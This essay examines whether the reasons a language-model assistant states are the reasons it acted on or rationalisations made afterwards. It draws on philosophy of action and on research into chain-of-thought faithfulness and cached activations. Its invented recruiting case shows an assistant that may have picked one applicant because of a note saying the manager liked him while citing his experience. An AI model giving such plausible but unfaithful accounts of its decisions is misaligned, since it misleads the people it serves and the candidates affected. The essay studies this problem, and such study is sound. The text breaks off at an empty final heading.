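# Whether an AI System's Stated Reasons Are the Reasons It Acted On or Rationalisations Made Afterwards

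## What is being judged, and how a language model explains itself

People often ask AI systems to explain their decisions, such as why they turned down a loan application or ranked one job applicant above another. Systems that run on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, answer readily and fluently. The answer may describe what produced the decision, or it may be a story that fits the decision but played no part in producing it. Both can have exactly the same wording, so anyone who relies on the answer needs something besides the wording to tell which it is.

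### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers distinguish several things that people ordinarily call a "reason". The following example adds a few details to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A woman hoovers her house early on a Saturday morning. The house needs it, and she will have no time later. The noise will also annoy her neighbour, who has been inconsiderate. She slept badly and is in a foul mood.

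A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. One example is that the house needs hoovering and she will have no time later. A motivating reason, also called the reason for which she acted, is the consideration the agent acted on. Here it could be the lack of time, the prospect of annoying the neighbour, or both. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the act happened, including causes the agent never considered. Her bad night is one if she would have let the neighbour sleep after a good night, even though she never thought of sleeping badly as a reason to hoover.

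The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can believe she has two reasons and act on only one of them. Suppose the woman started hoovering only out of spite. When the neighbour complains, she replies that she had no time later. Her reply is true and gives a good reason for hoovering early, but it is still a rationalisation, which is a reason that someone offers for an act but that the agent did not act on. Checking that a stated reason is true and relevant therefore cannot show that it is the real one. A rationalisation also need not be a lie. If the woman believes that lack of time was her reason, she is confabulating, which means giving a false account of one's own act or state without intending to deceive.

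Philosophers who follow Donald Davidson call any explanation that cites the agent's own reason a "rationalisation", without implying that it is false. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the word this way when it says that Othello's jealousy does not rationalise his killing of Desdemona, because jealousy explains the killing but is not the consideration he acted on. In disputes about AI systems, the word nearly always has its everyday, critical sense.

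### A recruiting case

In an invented case, a company uses an AI assistant, which runs on a language model, to compare two applicants, Ben and Clara, for one post. The assistant receives a file with the job description, both CVs and a colleague's note that the manager met Ben and liked him. Ben has seven years of relevant experience and Clara has six. Only Clara has a professional certificate that is listed as an advantage in the job description. The assistant recommends Ben and gives his greater experience as the reason.

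Ben's extra year of experience does count in his favour, but nobody can tell from the recommendation whether that or the note led the assistant to make it.

Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, describes a human counterpart in which a recruiter selects candidate A and cites A's skills. Candidate B is equally skilled, and the recruiter's implicit bias against B settles the choice. Logins suggests that A's skills might well be the recruiter's motivating reason, since the recruiter chose A in the light of them, even though they don't explain why A was chosen over B. The stated reason is hard to classify as either an honest report or a rationalisation, because the recruiter considered the skills but they made no difference between the two candidates. The same could be true of Ben's seven years.

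Some readers will doubt that a language model acts on any considerations. They can still ask which parts of the file changed its recommendation (the explanatory reasons) and whether its stated reason includes them.

### How a language model produces text

The information an assistant can use to explain itself depends on how it writes. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This is written $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of the token at position $i$ given all the tokens before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" lower probabilities. The program picks one token from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the text,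 and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token. A recommendation of two hundred words takes a few hundred such runs.

When the assistant writes "Ben", no sentence about his experience exists yet. The explanation would already be ready if a chatbot predicted its whole reply internally before showing any of it, but a quiz for non-experts in *PatchLens* (2026) lists that idea among its wrong answers.

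Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and a conversation does not change them. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. So if recommending Ben leaves behind anything the model could use in a later explanation, it must be in the text or in the activations.

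Some activations stay available after the model has finished processing the token they were computed for. In a transformer, the network design behind most large language models, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier positions matter and then uses the values from those positions. Later tokens cannot change an earlier token's key and value, so the program computes them once and stores them for reuse in the key-value cache, as the technical note *KV cache* explains.

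The cache holds more than a copy of the words. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, observe that the same question can leave different keys and values depending on which document the model read before it. The cache can also hold a conclusion. In an experiment in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), researchers had a model read a text, then changed a field that its decision depended on. They measured how far the decision moved on a scale from 0, the old decision, to 1, the decision after a fresh reading. When they recomputed the cache for the field alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028, so its decision was essentially unchanged. When they also recomputed everything after the field, the score was 1.0. While reading, the model had already worked out what the field implied and stored the result at later positions, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. The recruiting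 assistant might likewise hold something close to a verdict on Ben before it writes its first word.

These stored states can matter even when the words stay the same. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarise blocks of their own earlier text and then continue without the blocks. The researchers kept the wording of the summaries fixed, discarded the stored states, and recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone. The new states did not carry information about the missing blocks, and the researchers concluded that the original states had contributed to the model's reasoning.

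A new conversation starts without the old activations. If the manager opens one and pastes in only the recommendation, the model computes new activations from those words alone, without the CVs or the note. Pasting in the complete original text largely reproduces the old activations, because the model applies the same weights to the same text. How much is lost therefore depends on how much of the text is missing.

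### Before the act, alongside it, and afterwards

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) sorts explanations by whether the model produces them before, after, or together with its answer. The same division can also be applied to explanations of actions, and the information the model can draw on differs in each case.

A reason can come before the act, in a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls these chains "streams of synthetic text" and reports that the science of what they amount to is far from settled. The assistant might write a page comparing the two CVs before it names anyone. At that stage it has the file, the cached states from reading the file, and whatever it has written so far. Sun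 writes the process as two draws, first the reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, and then the answer $y$ from $p(y \mid x, r)$. Because the answer depends partly on $r$, a chain of thought can influence the act, whereas an explanation written later cannot. But it may not do so. The experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered models' final answers from activations that preceded the chain of thought, so a model may already have decided on its answer before it writes the reasoning.

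A reason can also appear alongside the act, in the same output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) prints a prompt of this sort, which demands an answer and one to three sentences of explanation in a single structured reply. A recruiting form with one box for the recommendation and another for the reason would do the same job. Sun writes the joint case as $p(z, y \mid x)$, with $z$ for the explanation. By the ordinary rules of probability this can be split in two ways:

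$$p(z, y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid x, y) = p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

A language model writes one token at a time, so the order of the boxes on the form determines whether it writes its reason before or after its recommendation. If the recommendation box comes first, "Ben" is already in the text when the model starts on the reason, so the written reason cannot have affected the choice.

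However, asking for a reason can affect the choice, because the model reads the request before choosing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking models to explain their answers changes how accurate the answers are. An assistant that has to fill in a reason box may pick a different applicant than it would without one.

A model gives an after-the-fact explanation when someone asks why it answered or acted as it did. The manager, for example, reads the recommendation and types "Why Ben?" *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) stresses that the reply comes from a separate, later computation that takes the finished answer as part of its input. That computation might reuse what drove the decision, or it might equally work backwards from the answer to construct a reason that a person would accept. Within the same conversation,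 the model has the file, the note, its own recommendation, the cached states and any chain of thought that the software has not removed, but in a new conversation it has only what the manager supplies.

A language model can retain information about how it produced an answer and use it when asked. Afendulev and colleagues had four models answer simple factual questions, sometimes from a document and sometimes from memory, and then asked each model which source it had used. Before asking, they replaced the cached states of the question and answer with states from another run, in which the question and answer had the same wording but the document was different. In every eligible case, the model's report switched to match the transplanted states, so the reports depended on traces left by the answering process and not only on the visible words. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models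 have no access to the processes behind their outputs, because a model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text. This result suggests that their claim is too strong. However, the models chose between only two labels, and the experiment does not establish that such reports are accurate in general. It is harder to tell whether a free-form explanation such as the assistant's uses any of this information.

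### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers on explainable AI distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The usual reference is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg took the terms from earlier work and complained that many of their colleagues failed to keep them apart. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since it gives the judge no cause for suspicion. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful,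 and whether or not the model was right.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they would trust the outputs whose highlighting looked sensible. But they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because they measure plausibility.

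This rules out the obvious way of checking the recruiting assistant, which is to consider whether its reason makes sense. "He has more experience" would make just as much sense if the assistant had chosen him only because of the note. Clara would dislike the reason "The manager likes him", but it might be the faithful answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test. In the recruiting case, the model's choice might have depended partly on the extra year and partly on the note. An explanation that cited only the year would then be partly faithful, but it would omit the note, which Clara would most want to know about.

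The philosophical question is what must be true of a stated reason for it to be the reason the agent acted on. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, observes that people who act for a reason typically know that reason in a distinctively first-personal way, and on the strictest view nobody acts intentionally without knowing, while acting, what they are doing and why. The empirical question is whether the reasons that language models state meet that standard, or any weaker one.

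## The strictest standard: knowing what one is doing, and why, while doing it

The strictest standard comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she tried to say what separates intentional actions from other things people do, such as blushing or treading on a snail in the dark. She looked for the difference in what the agent knows, whereas many later philosophers, following Davidson, look for it in what caused the action.

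### The question "Why?"

On Anscombe's account, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This sounds circular, and Anscombe acknowledges the danger. She responds by describing the range of answers people give, including those that refuse the question by showing that it does not apply.

The refusal that matters most here is "I was not aware I was doing that". People can also refuse the question because the movement was involuntary, like the jerk that sometimes comes as one falls asleep. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, adds a third kind of refusal, in which the person replies with evidence or a cause. Someone who says "I'll go for a run" and supports it with evidence that the run will happen is making a prediction rather than expressing an intention. "I was startled" gives the cause of someone's knocking a cup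 off the table, but not a reason for doing it. "For no particular reason", however, is not a refusal. Anscombe compares it to answering "None" when asked how much money is in one's pocket.

One action has many true descriptions, and the agent may know of it under only some of them. In Singh's example, a man sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If asked why he is spraying the lawn, he answers "to kill these weeds", but he is astonished if asked why he is spraying grass killer on it. He is intentionally spraying the lawn but not intentionally spraying it with grass killer, although he is doing only one thing. In the recruiting case, "recommending Ben" and "recommending the applicant the manager likes" likewise describe a single output.

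### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping to replenish a house's water supply with contaminated water, and he is doing that to poison the people who live there.

Anscombe calls this series of descriptions the A–D order. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention of the whole. He is also doing other things, such as tensing certain muscles and making the pump creak, but these do not belong in the series if he is unaware of them.

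The man need not recite any of this to himself. Anscombe finds something absurd in writing out practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do) in full, and says the point of doing so is to describe an order, not what goes on in the person's mind. She also argues that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning any extra feature it has at the time.

If no inner event determines what a person intended, he might seem free to choose his intentions afterwards by choosing his words. Anscombe raises this worry with a variant in which the man knows about the poison but replies, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". She holds that such an answer does not make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) instead classifies the poisoning as intentional because he foresees it, even though he does not intend it. On both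 views, what he intended depends on whether his reply is true, and a guilty man would have a strong motive to give the same reply.

Anscombe offers one check on such replies. A man is pumping to poison the household only if he treats "but pumping won't poison them" as incompatible with having that aim. If he accepts that the pipe to the house is broken and keeps pumping anyway, he is not, or is no longer, pumping to poison anyone.

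### Knowledge without observation

People normally know what they are intentionally doing without having to find out. Sarah Paul, a philosopher who disagrees with Anscombe about much of this, gives an example in 3:16 AM's *How Far Do You Have to Go Before It's a Crime*. Someone is standing on your foot and you protest. If he replies "Indeed, I now see that I am!", he was not doing it intentionally, because otherwise he would have known without looking.

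Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, discusses two cases from Anscombe. A woman opens a window, and when someone asks what she is doing, she answers at once, "Opening the window", without first watching her body to see what it is bringing about. Opening the window also throws a spot of light on the wall, but when someone asks about that, she has to work out that the window is causing it. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, similarly points out that we say people "notice" that they are tapping a foot or have crossed their legs, but not that they "notice" what they are doing intentionally.

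Anscombe calls this kind of knowledge practical knowledge and contrasts it with speculative knowledge, which comes from the things known. Suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might end up identical. But if both say butter and the basket contains margarine, the two men have made different mistakes. The detective can correct his by changing his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. The shopper cannot, because his mistake lies in what he bought.

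Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, describes the same thing on a smaller scale. If I think I am drinking my coffee and you tell me that the cup is yours, I change my mind about whose coffee it is, and I also put your cup down and pick up my own.

Anscombe also borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Campbell and Singh take "cause" here to mean a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. If I were drinking my coffee without knowing it, I would not be drinking it intentionally, so my knowledge is part of what makes the drinking an intentional action. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe thought that practical knowledge is also an efficient cause, which brings something about, as a push makes a door swing.

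### What exactly the agent must know

The knowledge condition runs together two demands:

- **Knowledge of the act.** Someone who is doing A intentionally knows, while doing it, that they are doing A.
- **Knowledge of the reason.** Someone who is doing A for reason R knows, while doing it, that they are doing A for R.

Most of the debate is about knowing what one is doing. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, quote three recent formulations of this knowledge condition, none of which refers to the agent's reason. But Anscombe's account involves knowing both what one is doing and why, because an agent who accepts the question "Why?" is in a position to answer it. Will Small, whom Shepherd and Carter also discuss, requires the agent to know what he is doing, why, and how.

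Anyone who knows why they are doing something also knows that they are doing it, but a person can know what they are doing without knowing why. The woman who hoovers early out of spite, but believes she is doing it because she is short of time, still knows that she is hoovering. The requirement to know why is therefore the one that matters when judging a stated reason.

The agent need not be thinking about the reason during the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, the knowledge "need not involve conscious belief", and a person can know why she is walking to the station while her mind is on something else. Being ready with an answer is not enough to meet the standard, however, because people can be ready to answer questions whose answers they do not yet know. Most adults, for example, can say what 17 × 24 is if given a minute to work it out.

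The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action notes that asking an agent "Why are you doing that?" lets the agent know that it is doing it. A correct reply is therefore poor evidence of what the agent knew before being asked.

So an agent can meet the standard if it first puts its reason into words when someone asks, but not if it first arrives at the reason then. In that case it fails whether the standard requires a conscious thought during the act or only background knowledge, because an agent that already knew its reason would not have had to find it. Readiness to answer counts only when the answer draws on something the agent already knew. And if, as Anscombe holds, the reason has to belong to the order that the action had for the agent at the time, a consideration the agent came upon later was not part of that order.

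Suppose someone says "I don't know why I did it", and a psychoanalyst later persuades him to accept some reason as his. Anscombe allows that there may be a causal explanation he did not know, but she denies that the reason he accepted was his all along, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Singh argues that Anscombe must also rule out cases in which an agent sincerely understands herself as acting for one reason while really acting for another. On that reading, the woman who understood her hoovering as a way of saving time did act for that reason, and the spite was only a cause. Most current writers would say that she was mistaken about her reason. Even on Anscombe's view, she could later lie about it or misremember it.

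### Intentions as beliefs: Velleman and Setiya

Anscombe says little about how anyone comes by such knowledge. David Velleman explains it by treating an intention as a belief that makes itself true. In the early version of his theory, this happens because people have a general desire to understand themselves. Suppose a woman thinks, "I will go to the store because of this very thought." If she then stays at home, the thought is false and she has misunderstood herself. Her desire to understand herself therefore gives her a motive to go, and the belief comes true because she holds it.

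Michael Bratman objected that the mechanism would apply to far too many beliefs. Someone who expects to trip over a step has the same motive to make that expectation come true, yet expecting to trip is not intending to. A person could also avoid being wrong about themselves more easily by dropping the belief. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own motives, and distinguished thought that directs action from thought that merely registers facts. Paul Grice had already complained that treating intentions as beliefs formed without prior evidence turns deciding into "licensed wishful thinking".

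Kieran Setiya agrees that intending involves believing and tries to explain what entitles people to that belief. On Schwenkler's reading of Setiya, a person who knows how to do something, and knows that she will do it if she intends to, is entitled to believe, without checking, that she is doing it. Schwenkler replies that ability does not guarantee success on a given occasion. A competent decorator who intends to paint a wall a perfectly uniform yellow may still have to look at the paint to know that he is succeeding.

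Campbell holds that practical knowledge is the intention itself, not a belief. This would explain why a mismatch between intention and action counts as a mistake in what the agent did. Lam replies that agents plainly do have beliefs about what they are doing, and that we still have to explain what supports those beliefs.

Velleman and Setiya both give the agent's belief a part in guiding the action, which an explanation composed afterwards cannot have.

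### Acting without knowing

There are several arguments for the knowledge condition. One is that a person who is doing something intentionally can properly say that she is doing it, and people can properly assert only what they know. Another is that the man at the pump can say, "I am moving my arm because I am pumping water", and it is hard to see how the fact that he is pumping water could be his reason unless he knows that he is.

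Davidson's carbon copier is the standard counterexample. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. Davidson has him say, "I do not know, or believe with any confidence, that I am succeeding." Davidson thinks that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly making them intentionally. The case counts against requiring either knowledge or belief that one is succeeding, and for a long time many philosophers considered it decisive.

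Michael Thompson replied that practical knowledge is knowledge of what is in progress. Normally a man whose first attempt yields five copies would make five more, so he can know throughout that he is making ten copies, just as someone can know that she is crossing a road even if she never reaches the other side. Davidson's case causes trouble only if the man has a single try. Thompson compares that to buying a lottery ticket, because the man may get what he wanted, but too much luck is involved for the result to illustrate intentional action.

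Setiya describes a case in which luck plays less of a part. A patient recovering from paralysis tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic, and does not know whether the hand is responding. It is, and he seems to be clenching it intentionally. Setiya suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident than he would otherwise be, even if he falls short of outright belief.

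Shepherd and Carter designed their main case to answer the objection that the agent merely got lucky. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, when the major-league average was .263. Suppose he intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, and does. The swing drew on years of practice and great control, so Shepherd and Carter conclude that he got the hit intentionally. But someone who succeeds only about a third of the time does not know, mid-swing, that he is succeeding. They suggest that a way of forming beliefs yields knowledge only if it is right closer to nine times in ten. Everyday life has plenty of similar cases, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl.

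Carlotta Pavese suggests that the condition can be saved by requiring only that the agent know that success is sufficiently likely. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of a pessimistic basketball player who thinks her chance of making a shot is 25 per cent when it is really 50. She makes the shot, apparently intentionally, although her estimate was wrong.

A more modest condition is harder to refute. Davidson himself held that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The copier knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat. Shepherd and Carter do not refute this version, though they regard it as a significant concession. It is a weak standard for a stated reason, because an assistant that knew only that it was recommending Ben would meet it without knowing why.

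Schwenkler gives up the claim that the condition holds without exception but keeps most of what Anscombe wanted from it. In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (2015), Schwenkler goes back to Aquinas, for whom practical knowledge is thought that "aims at production" of things within the agent's power. Medieval writers used the idea mainly to describe God's knowledge of creation. Nothing can thwart God, so he knows what he makes without having to check. Schwenkler argues that Anscombe went wrong by treating finite agents, who can be thwarted, too much like an infinite one. In later work, Schwenkler holds that acting with self-knowledge is the standard form of intentional action, so exceptions need a special explanation. Shepherd and Carter doubt that the exceptions are as unusual as this implies.

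They seem to have the stronger argument about knowledge of the act, but their cases are much weaker evidence against knowledge of the reason. The copier does not know whether ten copies are coming out, but he knows why he is pressing so hard, and Pujols has no doubt about why he is swinging. Strictly, the copier should say "because I am trying to make ten copies" and not "because I am making ten copies", but that is a small concession. A serious counterexample would need someone who acts for a reason without knowing what it is. Philosophers who think reasons work as causes believe such people are common.

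*What we know when we act* (Kearl, 2023) considers competent cyclists, who begin a right turn by steering slightly left, though many of them say and believe that they steer right. Kearl concludes that acting intentionally takes a kind of knowledge that shows in the performance and that the agent may be unable to state. This may be right about cycling, but it does not support trusting an agent's stated reasons, because a cyclist can turn perfectly and still explain the turn incorrectly.

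### Inference and observation

Paul rejects the idea that the agent's knowledge makes an action intentional. According to *Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018), Paul concludes that there is no interesting necessary connection between practical attitudes, such as intending, and cognitive ones, such as believing. People usually know what they are doing, but they know it by inference. For example, a woman knows she has decided to post a letter, has no reason to think anything is stopping her, and concludes that she is posting it. The inference can be so quick and automatic that the knowledge feels immediate.

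Paul's critics say that this turns the agent into a spectator. *Alienation or Regress* (2020), a reply to Paul, argues that inferentialism either leaves agents alienated from their own actions or falls into a vicious regress. Critics also object that inference cannot account for the first-personal character of this knowledge or its tight connection with acting intentionally.

Even if Paul's account is right, it does not support reasons that someone works out afterwards. Paul's agent infers what she is doing from a decision she already knows about, whereas a person who rationalises infers what the decision must have been from what she did. Peter Carruthers has defended a more radical view that comes closer to describing rationalisation. On this view, people know their own actions by the same processes they use to understand others, and understand themselves better only because they have more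 information.

Recent work also complicates the claim that practical knowledge does not rest on observation. Anscombe held that sight is only an aid in writing, since a person can write with their eyes shut. Li (2026), in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, replies that the writer still feels the pen and paper, and asks whether anyone could write with every sense cut off. Li builds on Adrian Haddock's 2024 proposal that knowing one is ringing a bell is a single piece of knowledge with two sides. The agent knows herself as the one acting, without having to identify who is doing it. She also knows the bell through her senses, and perceives it as someone acting on it rather than as a bystander.

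Li finds Haddock's proposal underdeveloped and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's account of consciousness to develop it. For Sartre, any awareness of an object is also an awareness of itself, without a further act of reflection. Li concludes that observation is a constitutive part of practical knowledge, not just an aid to it. If so, an agent can use the senses while acting and still have practical knowledge. But a man who learns that he is ringing a bell only by hearing it, and then realising that he is the one ringing it, lacks practical knowledge.

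### What would count for or against a language model

Suppose a language model can have something like an intention, though this is open to dispute. To meet the strict condition, the recruiting assistant must have had Ben's experience available as its reason while it was choosing, and its later explanation must draw on that.

It would count in the assistant's favour if, before it wrote "Ben", it already represented its choice as a choice of the more experienced applicant, and this representation helped to produce the name. The representation could be in the activations, so the lack of a written chain of thought would not count against the assistant. The man at the pump, likewise, can meet the standard without talking to himself. A page of reasoning would not be enough if the assistant would have made the same recommendation without it. On Velleman's account, the best candidate for meeting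 the standard would be a written plan that helps to bring about the choice it describes.

The reply to "Why Ben?" is weak evidence by itself, since the assistant could have worked backwards from its choice. If the assistant gave the same reason whatever had led to the choice, or if another system could match its explanations using only the file and the recommendation, that would count heavily against it. If Li is right about observation, the assistant could reread its own words and still meet the standard, but not if rereading were its only way of finding out why it had chosen Ben. It can know why it chose Ben without being sure he will do the job well, just as the copier can have doubts about the tenth copy and still know why he is pressing.

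Anscombe's two lists suggest another test, which is how the assistant responds when its stated reason proves false. Suppose the manager points out that the assistant misread a date and that Clara has more experience than Ben. If the assistant was trying to choose the more experienced applicant, it made a mistake and should switch to Clara, unless it had another reason for choosing Ben at the time. If it keeps Ben and now cites his communication skills instead, it is behaving more like the detective, who changes his list to match what is in the basket. But switching to Clara is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model might also switch because it tends to give way when a user objects.

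Even an assistant that met the condition could resemble Logins's recruiter. It could know that it was choosing Ben for his experience, and Clara would still have lost the job because of the note about the manager.

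## Other standards: reasons as causes, as considerations and as commitments

Anscombe's standard excludes any reason that an agent discovers only afterwards. Many philosophers find this too strict, because people seem to learn why they did something later, sometimes years later. In 1963, Davidson gave the best-known argument for a more permissive view.

### Reasons as causes

Davidson was arguing against philosophers, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, who held that a reason explains an act by redescribing it. One of them, A. I. Melden, gave the example of a driver who raises his arm. We understand why the driver does this once we learn that he is signalling a turn, and Melden thought that this explanation did not involve causes.

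Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe acts but thought this left something out. Suppose the driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows how to, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he was waving to a friend. He had a reason to signal and made the right movement, but he didn't make it for that reason. Similarly, a man who exercises may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet exercise for some other reason. Davidson proposed that causation makes the difference between merely having a reason for an act and doing it because of that reason.

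Davidson held that the reason for which someone acts consists of a favourable attitude (such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim) towards acts of a certain kind, and a belief that this act is of that kind. He called this pair a primary reason, and held that it must also cause the act. He called any explanation of this sort a "rationalization", without meaning it as a criticism.

The argument is partly a challenge to its opponents to explain what distinguishes the reason someone acted on from the other reasons that person had, if causation does not.

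On this view people can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and has two motives, to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner would rather believe the first was the reason, but the second may have caused the act. Davidson thought that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but that evidence can occasionally show they are mistaken. Singh concludes that to know an agent's reasons, one need only discover which mental states caused the act, whether or not the agent knew about them. A report made a year later can therefore be true even if the agent didn't know the reason at the time, and an outsider could be the one to discover it.

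Davidson also noticed that what people afterwards call *the* reason was often only one of many considerations at the time. If the recruiting assistant weighed Ben's experience together with his education and the manager's note, "He has more experience" could name a real cause and still give a misleading picture of the choice.

One objection to treating reasons as causes was that causes require laws, and no law connects reasons with acts, since people can respond differently to the same threat. Davidson replied that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He held that some law must apply when a reason causes an act, but it may be a law of physics or neurology that does not mention reasons. Likewise, someone could establish that the note influenced this recommendation without a general theory of how such notes influence language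 models.

It is harder to say how a reason has to cause an act. In Davidson's own example, a climber holds another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They cause the movement that would give him what he wants, but he does not let go for that reason, or intentionally at all. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

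In another case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must follow roughly the course the agent had planned. That excludes the pigs, since the gunman planned to kill with a bullet. It does not exclude the climber, because there the chain goes wrong between the thought and the movement. Davidson despaired of ever spelling out the right kind of causation.

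Anscombe thought no causal account could solve the problem. She argued that whatever causal connection a philosopher specified, we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. Singh notes that some recent defenders of Davidson have tried to solve it by appealing to dispositions, and that Sarah Paul has argued that Anscombe's side faces a version of the problem too. Even without a general solution, people can recognise clear cases such as the climber's.

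The problem does limit what an experiment on the recruiting assistant can establish. Suppose that deleting Ben's seventh year of experience from his CV changes the recommendation to Clara. The assistant may have chosen Ben because the extra year gave him more experience, or because it made his CV longer. The year is a cause in both cases, but "He has more experience" is a good account of the choice only in the first.

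The opposite result would not be conclusive either. Davidson allowed that a man may do something because he chose to, even if other forces would have made him do it anyway. Similarly, Ben's experience could have caused the recommendation even if the note would have been enough by itself. Deleting the extra year would then make no difference to the recommendation.

### Reasons as considerations

Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind, but when people give their reasons they mostly cite facts about the world. A man who takes an umbrella says he is taking it because it is raining, not because he believes it is raining. This led other philosophers to identify the reason with the consideration the agent acted on.

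In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh proposes the definition that an agent acts for a reason R if and only if the agent represents R as a normative reason for the act and this representation explains the act in the right way.

The first condition allows R to be a bad reason, or even false. One of Singh's characters, Koah, meets a mountain lion while hiking and decides to fight it because mountain lions are dangerous, which is true but no reason to fight one. Another, Alice, takes allergy medication because she wrongly believes that she is having an allergic reaction. Both still act for reasons. Similarly, if the recruiting assistant misread Ben's seven years' experience as nine and chose him for that, "He has nine years' experience" would be false about Ben but an accurate statement of the assistant's reason.

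A later change in the facts makes no difference either. In another example, Rodrigo expects his aunt to be ready to be picked up at about 5:30 because her flight is due at 5:00. A few seconds later the airline delays the flight, but he doesn't notice. Singh argues that Rodrigo's reason for his belief is still the same, because nothing in his mind has changed.

The second condition is needed because of people like Jordy, who recognises that volunteering for a charity would help others but is not moved by this. He volunteers to impress someone he is attracted to. If he later says that he did it to help others, he will be rationalising, like the woman who hoovered out of spite.

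In Jordy's case, if the recruiting assistant wrote "Ben's experience is a point in his favour" before it recommended him, that would suggest that the first condition was met. It would not show whether the point affected the recommendation.

Singh takes the "right way" in the second condition to require that the explanation make the act intelligible from the agent's point of view. This requirement is undemanding, since an intelligible act can still be foolish. He leaves open whether such explanations are causal, but accepts that his account must exclude cases like the climber's. He therefore faces Davidson's difficulty too, though he says more about what the right kind of explanation would have to achieve.

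Some critics think that the first condition requires too much thought. Small children and some animals appear to act for reasons, but it is odd to credit them with a concept of what counts in favour of what. Singh replies that the representation need not amount to a belief and that the agent need not be able to put it into words. He adds that if small children really act for reasons, they must have the concept. This makes the condition hard to test, because any evidence that a creature acts for reasons will also count as evidence that it has the concept.

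Singh answers a different objection in a similar way. Luke goes downstairs yet again to check that the front door is locked, fully aware that this is irrational. Singh says that either Luke still represents the slight chance that the door is unlocked as some reason to go, or he is acting compulsively and not for that reason. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* suggests a third possibility, that someone can respond to the force of a reason without judging or taking it to be a reason. This suggestion depends on a controversial theory of what normative reasons are, but if the suggestion is right, the first condition is too strong.

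This standard is still more lenient than Anscombe's, because an agent can represent a consideration as favouring an act without knowing that it is acting on that consideration. It is more demanding than Davidson's in one respect, because he allows the favourable attitude to be an urge the person never thinks worth satisfying, such as a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint.

### Reasons as commitments

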